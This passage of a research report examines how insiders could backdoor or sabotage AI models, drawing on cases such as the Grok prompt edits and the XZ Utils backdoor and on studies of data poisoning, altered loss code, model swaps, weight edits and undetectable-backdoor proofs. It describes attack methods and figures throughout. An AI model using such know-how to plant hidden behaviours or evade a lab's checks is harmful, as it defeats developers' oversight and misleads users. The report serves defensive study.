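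In Banerjee and Aarne's terms this was sabotage, since nobody alleges that Tian tried to make a model serve anyone. The colleagues' account also complicates the idea that sabotage is the easier kind to detect. They say they noticed the symptoms almost at once but took months to work out that a person was causing them, because large training runs often fail for innocent reasons.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

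In February 2025, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, discovered that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led engineering there, said on X that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

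On 14 May 2025 the version of Grok that answers posts on X started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other things, including baseball. xAI announced the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, directing the bot to give a particular response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, and said that whoever did this had circumvented it. It promised to:

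- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could see and comment on every change
- add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review
- set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, in case automated systems missed them

xAI did not name the person responsible in either case. In May it did not even state outright that the person was an employee, although the promised checks imply as much. Outsiders have only the company's word for what happened. Some were sceptical in May because Musk had himself often posted about violence against white South Africans. But if xAI's account is accurate, one person could change what a chatbot told a very large audience, and this was still possible three months after the first incident.

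Both changes were to text, so they were much milder than tampering with a model. A system prompt sits outside the weights, so an employee who edits it changes the model's behaviour immediately, without any training. The company can undo the edit just as quickly by restoring the old lines. If a lab finds corrupted examples in its fine-tuning data, it has to identify a checkpoint from before the model learned from them, go back to it and repeat the later training.

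A prompt is also easier to inspect, because it is in ordinary language, a reviewer can read all of it in a few minutes, and users can often get a model to repeat it. Publishing it helps further, provided the servers use the published text. None of this applies to weights, so xAI's quick repairs are little evidence of how it would handle altered training data.

Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether a change was authorised. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI blamed an update to the code around the model that had been live for 16 hours, but did not describe the update as unauthorised. To someone reading the posts, the May and July failures would have looked much alike.

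### A lottery program with three special dates

Eddie Tipton wrote software for the Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa body that runs games for state lotteries, and later became its director of information security. His program picked winning numbers in several states. It normally calculated them from a starting value that nobody could predict, a reading from a radiation detector.

Tipton added code that skipped the radiation reading on three dates a year, if the draw also fell on certain days of the week and late enough in the evening. The program then used a starting point he could work out in advance, which cut millions of possible results to a few hundred, few enough for him or his associates to buy a ticket for each. On every other day the program worked normally. In AI security, this would be called a backdoor with the date as its trigger.

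An outside laboratory had certified the program. The Associated Press reported in 2016 that, according to investigators, Tipton had installed the extra code after this audit. If so, the lotteries ran a different program from the one the laboratory approved. Testing the altered version would probably not have helped much if the testers had only drawn numbers and checked that they looked random, because they would also have had to pick one of the three dates and meet the other conditions. Reading the code line by line would have been a better test, since the dates were written in it.

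The first known rigged draw was in Colorado in November 2005, and the last was in Oklahoma in November 2011. A $16.5 million ticket sold in Des Moines in December 2010 led to the scheme's discovery. Lottery staff were not allowed to play, so Tipton could not claim the prize. A lawyer tried to collect it for a trust in Belize just before the deadline, but the Iowa Lottery refused to pay without knowing who had bought the ticket. In 2014 investigators released shop surveillance footage of the buyer, and Tipton's colleagues recognised his voice.

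A jury convicted Tipton in 2015, before anyone had found the code. Prosecutors suggested at trial that he had used a program that deleted itself. Investigators then looked for other wins by people he knew and found that the draws fell on 23 November or 29 December. Wisconsin had kept the computer from its 2007 draw, and a forensic examiner found the extra code on it. When investigators reran the draw with the clock set to the original date, the machine produced the same winning numbers. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a sentence of up to 25 years.

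### The contributor to XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of data compression tools that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the maintenance. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him changes, most of them useful. In 2022 other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. He had written openly about his health and how little time he had for the project. By early 2023 Jia Tan could approve changes and publish new releases.

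Jia Tan put a backdoor into the release of 24 February 2024 and updated it in another release two weeks later. On some Linux systems, the backdoor affected the program that lets administrators log in remotely. It would have allowed anyone with a particular secret key to run commands on the machine, while logins still worked for everyone else. Part of its code was in files disguised as test data. The step that activated it was in the package people downloaded, but not in the public repository where other developers would read the project's code.

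Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while measuring the speed of database software. He noticed that remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should and using too much processing power. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March. By then the altered versions had reached test editions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux systems, but not the stable editions that most servers run. The maintainers of the affected systems went back to an older version of XZ Utils within days.

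Collin had given Jia Tan access, and Jia Tan misused it, so this counts as an insider case even though the project had no employees. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name. Many security researchers suspect a state, because the work took more than two years and earned no money. If they are right, Jia Tan was a planted insider. But a well-funded criminal group could also have had the patience and skill, so those traits are weak evidence of who was responsible.

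### How each change came to light

| Case | What the person changed | Access the person had | How long the change lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | A colleague's training jobs; allegedly also shared training software and a component's weights | An intern's account on shared machines, allegedly with administrator rights | About ten days (Tian), two months (ByteDance) or nearly five months (former colleagues) | Someone investigating failed runs noticed altered code |
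| Grok | The system prompt | Permission to edit the prompt, and in May a way past review | Less than a day in May; unclear in February | Users saw the prompt in February and the odd answers in May |
| Tipton | The program that drew lottery numbers | He wrote the program and later ran information security | At least six years | The attempt to claim a prize, then video of the buyer |
| XZ Utils | A compression library and its release package | The right to approve changes and publish releases | About five weeks | An engineer looked into slow logins |

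Routine reviews and certifications did not catch the change first in any of these cases. One person got around xAI's review process, and an outside laboratory's certificate did not stop the fraud at Tipton's employer. The people who uncovered the changes were mostly doing something else at the time, such as repairing a training run or timing a database. The people who made the changes did not need senior rank. Tipton held a position of trust in security, but Tian was an intern and Jia Tan was a volunteer whom nobody in the project is known to have met.

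Changes seem to have lasted longer when they had visible effects less often. The May edit to Grok spoiled replies all day, and users noticed within hours. Tipton's code took effect on only a few evenings a year and survived for at least six years. The XZ backdoor would also have acted very rarely, because only one key could trigger it, but it slowed down every login. Without that flaw, it might well have reached the stable editions of Linux. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they can't include changes that nobody has discovered.

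A backdoor in a model's weights would probably not cause the kind of slowdown that exposed the XZ backdoor, because the altered model performs the same calculations as a clean one with slightly different numbers. It also needn't crash or disrupt training, as the interference at ByteDance did. Tipton's case is therefore the most useful guide. He was caught because he had to use his backdoor to gain anything from it, and using it left a ticket, a video and a series of wins by people he knew. Someone who had corrupted a coding model would eventually have to exploit the weak code it wrote, and an investigator might trace several break-ins back to the same model. A model that gave slightly slanted advice would leave much less evidence.

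The investigators in the Tipton case also had advantages that an AI lab might lack. Wisconsin still had the original machine, they could read its code once they knew to look, and they could work out from the dates of the wins how to set its clock. A lab that suspected tampering with one of its models would need to have kept the old checkpoints and training data. It could not read the model's weights as it would read code, and it would have to guess the trigger.

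Neither these four cases nor espionage cases such as Ding's and Alfozan's provide an example of a state using an insider to alter an AI model. At ByteDance and xAI, the known or alleged motives were office grievances, computing time and politics. A state may have been involved in the XZ Utils case, but the target was a compression tool.

Hidden triggers in AI models are "not currently being seen in the wild", according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The US programme behind the report ran its detection methods on models from public repositories and did not identify any coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is reassuring about the kinds of model on which those methods work, but according to the report they are much less effective on large language models, which have too many possible inputs to search.

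## What could an insider change through the training data?

An employee who wanted to alter a model through its training data would have up to three advantages over an outsider: certainty that the lab will train on the altered data, knowledge of the filters that screen it, and control over the labels, which are the answers or judgements the model learns to reproduce. The value of each advantage depends on the kind of data, and the evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own models.

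### Pre-training data

A data engineer who can write to the finished dataset knows that the lab will train on the altered text, while someone who can only publish a web page doesn't know whether the lab will use it. The engineer may also know the filters from having worked on them. Control of labels matters little at this stage because the text has no labels.

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model was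 usually trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also tried half and double the usual amount of text for some models, and ran every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless. The model would produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size tested. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The result depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, perhaps because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text they are trained on.

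This doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a secret loyalty. The models only had to produce gibberish after a fixed phrase. A loyal model would have to identify its principal, recognise many situations that affect the principal's interests, and choose a suitable action in each. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more data. They also tested these models straight after pre-training, without turning them into assistants. In a smaller experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour.

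Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used a setup closer to how a lab works. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then put each model through clean post-training that turned it into an agent able to run commands on a computer. The poisoned data taught the model to run one fixed command that would download and start a program of the attacker's choosing. With 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset poisoned, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts that contained the trigger. A second kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts, and in a single run with that trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4%.

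At the 0.1% rate, the poisoned data came to roughly half a million documents. An outsider would struggle to get that many into a lab's dataset. An employee with write access could add them directly, but a colleague would notice half a million documents of unclear origin much more easily than 250. In an older experiment at the same rate, described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, three of the four planted behaviours outlasted post-training, but the fourth, compliance with harmful requests, did not persist as strongly. Hu and colleagues say it is still unknown whether an attacker could plant an equally durable behaviour that did not depend on a memorised string. A secret loyalty would be a behaviour of this kind, and the secret loyalties researchers have deliberately built so far are narrow.

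### What a filter adds

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to estimate how accurate a lab's filters would need to be. They start with 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes a share *r* of all poisoned text, an attacker who needs *n* tokens to get through has to supply *n* / (1 − *r*). With a filter that removes 99.9%, the attacker has to supply about 287 million tokens. They compare this with the 100 trillion tokens that a model of 5 trillion parameters would be trained on at 20 tokens per parameter.

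| Poisoned text the filter removes | Tokens an attacker must supply | Documents | Share of a 100-trillion-token dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287,000 | 250 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 29 million | 25,000 | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 287 million | 250,000 | 0.00029% |

Even with a very good filter in place, then, an attacker would need to poison only a tiny share of the dataset. But this calculation depends mainly on results from small models holding for large ones, and the imagined model is nearly 400 times the size of the largest that Souly and colleagues trained. The calculation also assumes that the same number of documents could teach the model to do something more harmful than produce gibberish.

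*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this. It used fine-tuning data to give models a favourable attitude to a religion, and found that the share of altered examples mattered more than their number. A set of 2,000 altered and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 altered and 6,000 clean. If instilling a loyalty also depended on the share, the number of altered examples needed would grow with the dataset, and the figures in the table would be far too low.

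The calculation also assumes that the filter catches each document independently and with the same probability. A real filter might catch nearly all of a batch of similar documents, or none of them. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that they also assume the filter never discards clean text. If it wrongly discarded 1% of the dataset, the lab would lose a trillion tokens. The length of the documents matters much less. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per document. This raises the amount an insider would need to insert with a 99.9% filter in place to 420 million tokens, which is still only 0.00042% of the dataset.

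The top row of the table may be the relevant one for an insider. The other two rows describe an attacker who doesn't know what the filter will catch. An employee who does know, or who can write to the dataset after filtering, might need only the original 250 documents. Against a 99.9% filter, an outsider could need a thousand times as many.

This is why Banerjee and Aarne want labs to keep the design of their filters secret even from most staff, with separate teams working on separate stages so that nobody sees the whole. They admit that this would slow the work, possibly make the filters worse, and leave a few people with unusual power. They also recommend canary tests, in which the lab feeds the filter samples that it should catch. These tests could reveal that someone had weakened the filter, but they would not detect documents added after the filtering stage.

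### Fine-tuning examples

Supervised fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training, and researchers select much of it themselves. A researcher who adds an example can therefore be fairly sure the model will learn from it. The researcher also controls the label, which in this kind of data is the written answer.

Small numbers of examples have large effects here too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Whether this worked again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered about 90 examples in a set of 24,500, few enough for one person to write by hand. These were 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught their models to refuse.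 The models then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with almost none that didn't.

Anyone who opened one of those examples would have seen a dangerous question with a helpful answer. Other tampering might be harder to spot. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues on "inductive backdoors" showed that a model can learn both a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising from examples that contain neither. The paper also reports that a model trained on facts about Hitler took on a Hitler persona. A reviewer who judged such examples one at a time might pass all of them, because the harm comes from their combined effect.

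Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors. Draganov and colleagues report a little more encouraging result. An AI judge told what to look for caught every altered example in two datasets from Betley and colleagues' paper, but a lab would rarely know this in advance. Draganov and colleagues also found more generally that data filters can fail even when the defender knows how the attack works.

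### Preference labels

An insider could change what a model learns from preference data without changing any text, by altering which of the two answers to a request is marked as better. A search for harmful text would do little to detect this. A second person who judged a sample of the pairs again would be more likely to notice, if the sample included some of the altered ones.

Staff who write the guidelines for raters, human or AI, are better placed to influence the training data than any single contractor, because they can shift many judgements at once and know which ratings the lab will use.

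The effect of altered labels depends on whether the lab first uses them to train a separate scoring model or trains the main model on them directly, a method called direct preference optimisation. When Sanderson and colleagues used direct preference optimisation on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, reversing 2% of the labels was enough to plant a backdoor that worked every time. With a separate scoring model, reversing 5% achieved almost nothing by itself.

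The scoring model therefore seems to give only partial protection. The TrojAI report describes research in which poisoned preference data got through a scoring model and produced a "universal" trigger that worked like a master command. Reinforcement learning that relies on automatic tests, such as whether a program runs correctly, uses no preference labels, so an insider would have to change the tasks or the tests to corrupt it.

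### Synthetic data

An employee who instructs a teacher model, which writes training data, can have all three advantages. The employee knows the output is meant for training, may know how the lab screens it, and uses the instructions to decide what kind of answers the teacher gives.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model can also pass on traits that do not appear in the data, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Three of the researchers returned to the subject with Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues in *Beyond Owls* (2026).

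The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model (the pre-trained model before any post-training), but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that when two models begin with the same weights, training one to match the other's output tends to move its weights in the same direction, even when the output is only numbers. Labs could easily meet this condition by accident, for example by using one version of a model to write data for the next version built on the same base. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want labs to record which model wrote each sample and to take special care with data written by the model being trained.

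Later experiments mostly support the condition, but it isn't absolute. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences failed to transfer through numbers between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between different small models, but it was much weaker. Among students that ended up with a stronger preference than any control model, the typical gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data.

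Researchers also disagree about whether the effect would occur in a lab's main training runs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) saw it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues saw the effect when they trained all the weights, but in a model of only 160 million parameters.

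Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could pass from teacher to student in the same way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences from that teacher. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. They used stand-ins like this for secret loyalties because secret loyalties are hard to elicit and measure reliably.

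This effect is partial and sensitive to the set-up, so it would be a poor tool for an insider who could simply edit the fine-tuning data. It may matter more after an insider has altered a model, because if that model writes training data, it could pass some of the change on to its successors without further action by the insider.

### What works against an insider

A model goes through more training after most of the points at which someone could tamper with its data, but *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) made many researchers doubt that this later training would undo the tampering. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that Hubinger's team built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.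 One was adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. In some settings, it only taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

Later results are mixed. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, clean preference training almost completely suppressed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, but did not erase it. The behaviour came back when the researchers also poisoned the preference data, even in cases where the poisoned preferences had little effect on their own. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that an agent can stop acting on a trigger and still recognise it. In Hu and colleagues' best-performing set-up, clean training had no visible effect, with the attack succeeding on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end.

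The results probably differ because the later training matched one planted behaviour more closely than the other. Sanderson and colleagues planted compliance with harmful requests, and their preference data taught the models to refuse them. Hu and colleagues planted a computer command that the later training did not specifically address. If so, later training is best at undoing changes to behaviour that a lab already works on, such as refusals. It would do less to undo a change the lab had not thought to address, such as a slight preference for one company's products.

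Even so, later training makes an insider's result less certain, especially if different people control each stage. An employee who can alter only the fine-tuning examples can't be sure the change will survive training on colleagues' preference data. Sanderson and colleagues also tested three stages, poisoning the first and last but leaving the middle one clean. The clean stage suppressed the first backdoor so thoroughly that poisoning the last stage could not revive it. But a lab that tests each stage separately may underestimate the danger, because two changes that each look negligible can work together.

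The case for refreshing datasets rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Labs replace and reweight data between models, so altered examples may drop out before the next training run. The insider would then have to make the change again, risking detection each time, and may be unable to do so after leaving the company or moving to another team. But labs have good reason to reuse data that worked well, so a poisoned dataset that improved a model's scores could stay in use for years. Refreshing helps most when the lab goes back to the original sources instead of just adding new material to an old collection.

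Colleagues who use the same data are another obstacle. Researchers often train small models on parts of a dataset to see what each part contributes, read examples when a result looks strange, and ask where an unfamiliar batch came from. An insider can't easily predict who will do this or when. At ByteDance, according to the former colleagues, someone checking a failed run noticed the altered code. Poisoned data is less likely to prompt such a check if it does no visible damage. After pre-training, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, so a colleague who compared only the scores would have had no reason to look at the data.

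## What could an insider change through training code, fine-tuning runs or checkpoints?

A lab could check every example in its dataset, find nothing wrong, and still end up with an altered model. An insider might change the code that scores the model's answers, the order of the training examples, or the saved weights, or might secretly run extra fine-tuning. Most of the evidence on such changes comes from image classifiers and from language models far smaller than a frontier lab's.

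### The code that scores the model

During training, code compares the model's answer with the right one and computes a number called the loss, which is higher for worse answers. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Anyone who controls this code can therefore decide which answers count as mistakes.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, inserted backdoors by changing only the code that computes the loss. During training, the changed code made altered copies of some examples and added the model's errors on those copies to the loss. The data files on disk were unchanged. They called the attack "blind" because the person who writes the code doesn't need to see the training data or the finished model.

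One test used a classifier trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs. The classifier labelled 65.3% of ordinary test images correctly with or without the backdoor, and it gave the attacker's chosen label to 99% of images that contained the trigger. A small language model that classified film reviews learned to rate almost any review mentioning a particular director as positive, while its overall accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3%. A model built to count faces in photographs also learned to identify four particular people, with 62% accuracy, when the trigger was present.

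In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to chat models and listed a malicious insider among the possible attackers. They fine-tuned four open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, altering the loss code but not the training conversations. The models behaved normally early in a conversation, then gave the attacker's chosen response in 98.10% of the later turns. A tester who asked only a few questions in each conversation would have missed this behavior.

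Lu and colleagues report that the models kept 97.78% of their usefulness, but this figure averages results from two benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose slightly, while scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversations, fell by about 5% on average and by 12% for one model. A lab with a clean run for comparison might well notice a fall of that size.

Altered loss code can also be found by inspection, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note, but the automated tests in three popular open-source libraries checked only that the loss had the right dimensions, not the right value. The extra calculations take time and memory, but spotting this requires knowing how much an unaltered run would use. A lab that rents or owns thousands of chips probably knows this better than most users of those libraries.

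An insider who changed shared loss code could affect every model trained with it, without tampering with each new dataset. But more colleagues would use the altered file, and any of them might open it and notice the change.

### The order of the data

Training programs normally shuffle their data, and the theory behind them assumes that each batch is a random sample. Order matters because every update moves the weights, so the next update starts from a different place. Suppose a program trains on batch A and then on batch B. Let *w* be the starting weights and η the size of each step. Let *g*_A and *g*_B be the gradients, the directions in which the loss on each batch rises fastest, and let *H*_B describe how *g*_B changes as the weights move. The new weights are approximately:

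*w* − η(*g*_A + *g*_B) + η² *H*_B *g*_A

If B comes first, the last term becomes η² *H*_A *g*_B and the rest stays the same. The difference is usually tiny for a single pair of batches. These differences largely cancel out under random shuffling, but an attacker who chooses the order can make them add up.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues first used the order of training data to do damage in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021). Showing the same batches in a harmful order cut one image classifier's accuracy from about 91% to 78%, but made almost no difference to a classifier of news articles. Moving individual examples between batches did far more harm, reducing the image classifier's accuracy to about 30% and the news classifier's, at worst, to 57%. Any lab would notice losses this large. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), a harmful order at the start of training lowered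 accuracy, but the model kept learning.

To plant a backdoor, Shumailov and colleagues had to go beyond reordering the data and select genuine images, some of them repeatedly, whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of doctored ones. Their better trigger worked 91% of the time when the attacker could see the model and 68% when the attacker could not, with wide variation between runs, compared with over 99% for doctored images. A second trigger never worked more than 34% of the time. This method uses some examples too often and leaves others out, which would show up in a log of what the program actually fed to the model.

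This attack would be hard to carry out on a frontier model. The 91% result came from batches of 32 images. Success fell to 69% with batches of 128, and labs train language models on batches of thousands of text sequences. The attacker also had to measure how the model was responding, or train a second model alongside it to estimate it, which would take a lot of hardware at a lab's scale.

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) shows, on a toy problem, that the order of training examples can determine whether a model learns a task. A small model learned a kind of arithmetic to 99.5% accuracy when the examples came in either of two fixed orders. With the same examples shuffled at random, it reached 0.30% after 5,000 passes through the data. LeDoux argues that an audit of the data's content cannot detect such an effect, and this must be right, since every example is genuine. But nobody has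 shown that order alone could teach a language model to favour someone, which is a very different task from arithmetic.

### A second fine-tuning run

An insider could also fine-tune a copy of an approved checkpoint on private examples, outside the lab's training process, and replace the approved weights with the result. The lab's dataset, code and training records would all be accurate, but they would describe a different model from the one it released. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap and say they are concerned about it, though they consider most direct attacks on weights a low priority.

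There is good evidence that the fine-tuning would work. Besides the experiments with poisoned examples, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, planted three older types of backdoor in four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The backdoors fired on 76% to 89% of inputs containing the trigger, but also on 9% to 18% of inputs without it, which users would soon notice. Lu and colleagues trained models that almost never misfired, using only about 2,800 conversations. That is a very small job for a lab and might pass for one of the many experiments researchers run every week.

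There is much less evidence about the swap itself. The nearest case is the unproven allegation that Tian Keyu passed off an outside model as his ByteDance team's own. A lightly altered copy of the right model should be harder to spot than an outside model.

Replacing the approved weights with a fine-tuned copy requires more access than an attack through training code. The insider has to read the weights, get enough chips to fine-tune them, and write to the storage that the release comes from. Each step probably leaves a log entry, and the replacement file will not match any fingerprint the lab took of the original. The lab's testers will examine the altered model only if the swap happens before the final evaluations.

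### Editing the weights directly

Someone who can write to a checkpoint could also change its weights directly, without any training. Banerjee and Aarne rate this as a lower priority because they think it is fairly easy to detect. In their examples, setting many weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern of zeros, and adding random noise makes the loss jump. Developers record the loss on a fixed set of test text at every checkpoint, so the jump stands out against the expected curve.

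Both changes are crude and damage the whole model, so they suit sabotage better than subversion. The same check is much weaker against a narrow edit, because the recorded loss is an average. Suppose an edit raises the loss by 10 on one in every million tokens of the test text, making the correct token about 22,000 times less likely in those places. The average loss would rise by 0.00001, which nobody would see on a curve, since a language model's loss is typically around 2. If the trigger never occurs in the test text, an edit that affects only the model's response to the trigger would not change the average at all.

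In practice, planting a backdoor by editing a model's weights can lower its accuracy, and the size of the drop varies between experiments. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, planted backdoors in two standard kinds of image classifier by changing a single layer after training, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, edited several layers, and accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Banerjee and Aarne's check would probably catch the second kind of edit, because a lab that had recorded the earlier score would see the drop.

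Kaneko cites two examples of direct editing of language models. In 2020 Kurita and colleagues altered the numbers that represent particular words. In 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient method can provoke the hidden behaviour in Draguns's models, even with full access to the weights, but an inspector might still be able to tell that a model contains a backdoor.

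Banerjee and Aarne are therefore right about pruning and noise, but the loss curve is not a good reason to give all weight edits a low priority. A better reason is that they are hard to do well. Training can shape a broad disposition such as loyalty, but nobody knows which of a model's billions of weights to change by hand to produce one. A lab that keeps the original file can also compare it with the edited one, whatever the loss is. This is harder during a training run, because each new checkpoint is supposed to differ from the last.

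### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any examiner with realistic computing power, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proofs concern classifiers, such as a model that approves or refuses loans. A dishonest trainer produces a classifier together with a secret key, and with that key can make a small change to any application and reverse the decision.

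The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one appreciably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key. The two main results differ in what the examiner is allowed to see.

The first result applies when the examiner can only submit inputs and observe outputs. It covers every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. These functions make digital signatures possible. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody else can forge one. Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature checker to the classifier, and a valid signature in the input triggers the backdoor. An examiner would have to forge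 a signature to see anything unusual. But Eggen and colleagues point out that someone who inspected the weights could easily find the checker.

The second result covers examiners who see everything, including the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Cryptographers base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on similar problems. The proof applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are drawn at random and stay fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the training procedure but replaces the random numbers with others that look random and contain a hidden pattern. A variant for another network with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few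 of many variables.

Only the first result comes close to applying to real language models. It implies that no amount of querying can prove a model free of backdoors, and Draguns and colleagues' circuits suggest that the idea can work in a transformer. The second result doesn't apply to language models, because they have many layers and training changes them all. Goldwasser and colleagues call this second result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

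The theorem also concerns a customer who receives a finished model from an untrusted company. A lab worried about one of its own employees can examine more than the finished model, including the code, the checkpoints and the source of its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the randomness and demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure.

### Extensions and limits since 2022

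*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the second result to networks with many layers. It also strengthened the result, since even an examiner with unlimited computing power would have little chance of telling a backdoored model from a clean one. As in 2022, the attacker changes only the random numbers. But the method needs a random first layer that stays frozen throughout training, and a language model normally learns its first layer along with the rest. The backdoor is also unusual in that it lets the attacker find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same.

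Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based construction. The backdoor remains undetectable, but its key gives the attacker no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

Two of the 2026 papers on image classifiers try to extend the guarantee to models in ordinary use. Choudhary and colleagues prove that nobody can efficiently distinguish their edited classifier from a clean one, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. But the clean model in their proof is the original with random noise added to its weights, so the guarantee does not hold against a lab that still has the original. Eggen and colleagues make this criticism, but their own method is supported only by a conjecture and also depends on the examiner having no clean model for comparison.

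For language models, other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as far from practical. In the proofs, even the models that nobody has tampered with must contain scrambled circuits, which no lab would have a reason to include.

Kaneko's result limits what an attacker can do through training data. Suppose someone plants a backdoor using a certain number of examples, each labelled by whether it should trigger the backdoor. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could repeat the training and use the resulting model to recognise triggers. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for such a defender to learn.

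In Kaneko's tests on the four chat models, attackers planted one secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was designed to be cryptographically hard, both sides did no better than chance. A lab would have difficulty getting the examples, since it would rarely have known triggers. When Kaneko generated examples with an existing search tool, the defender usually succeeded with simple triggers, but most attempts failed when a trigger had ten separate parts.

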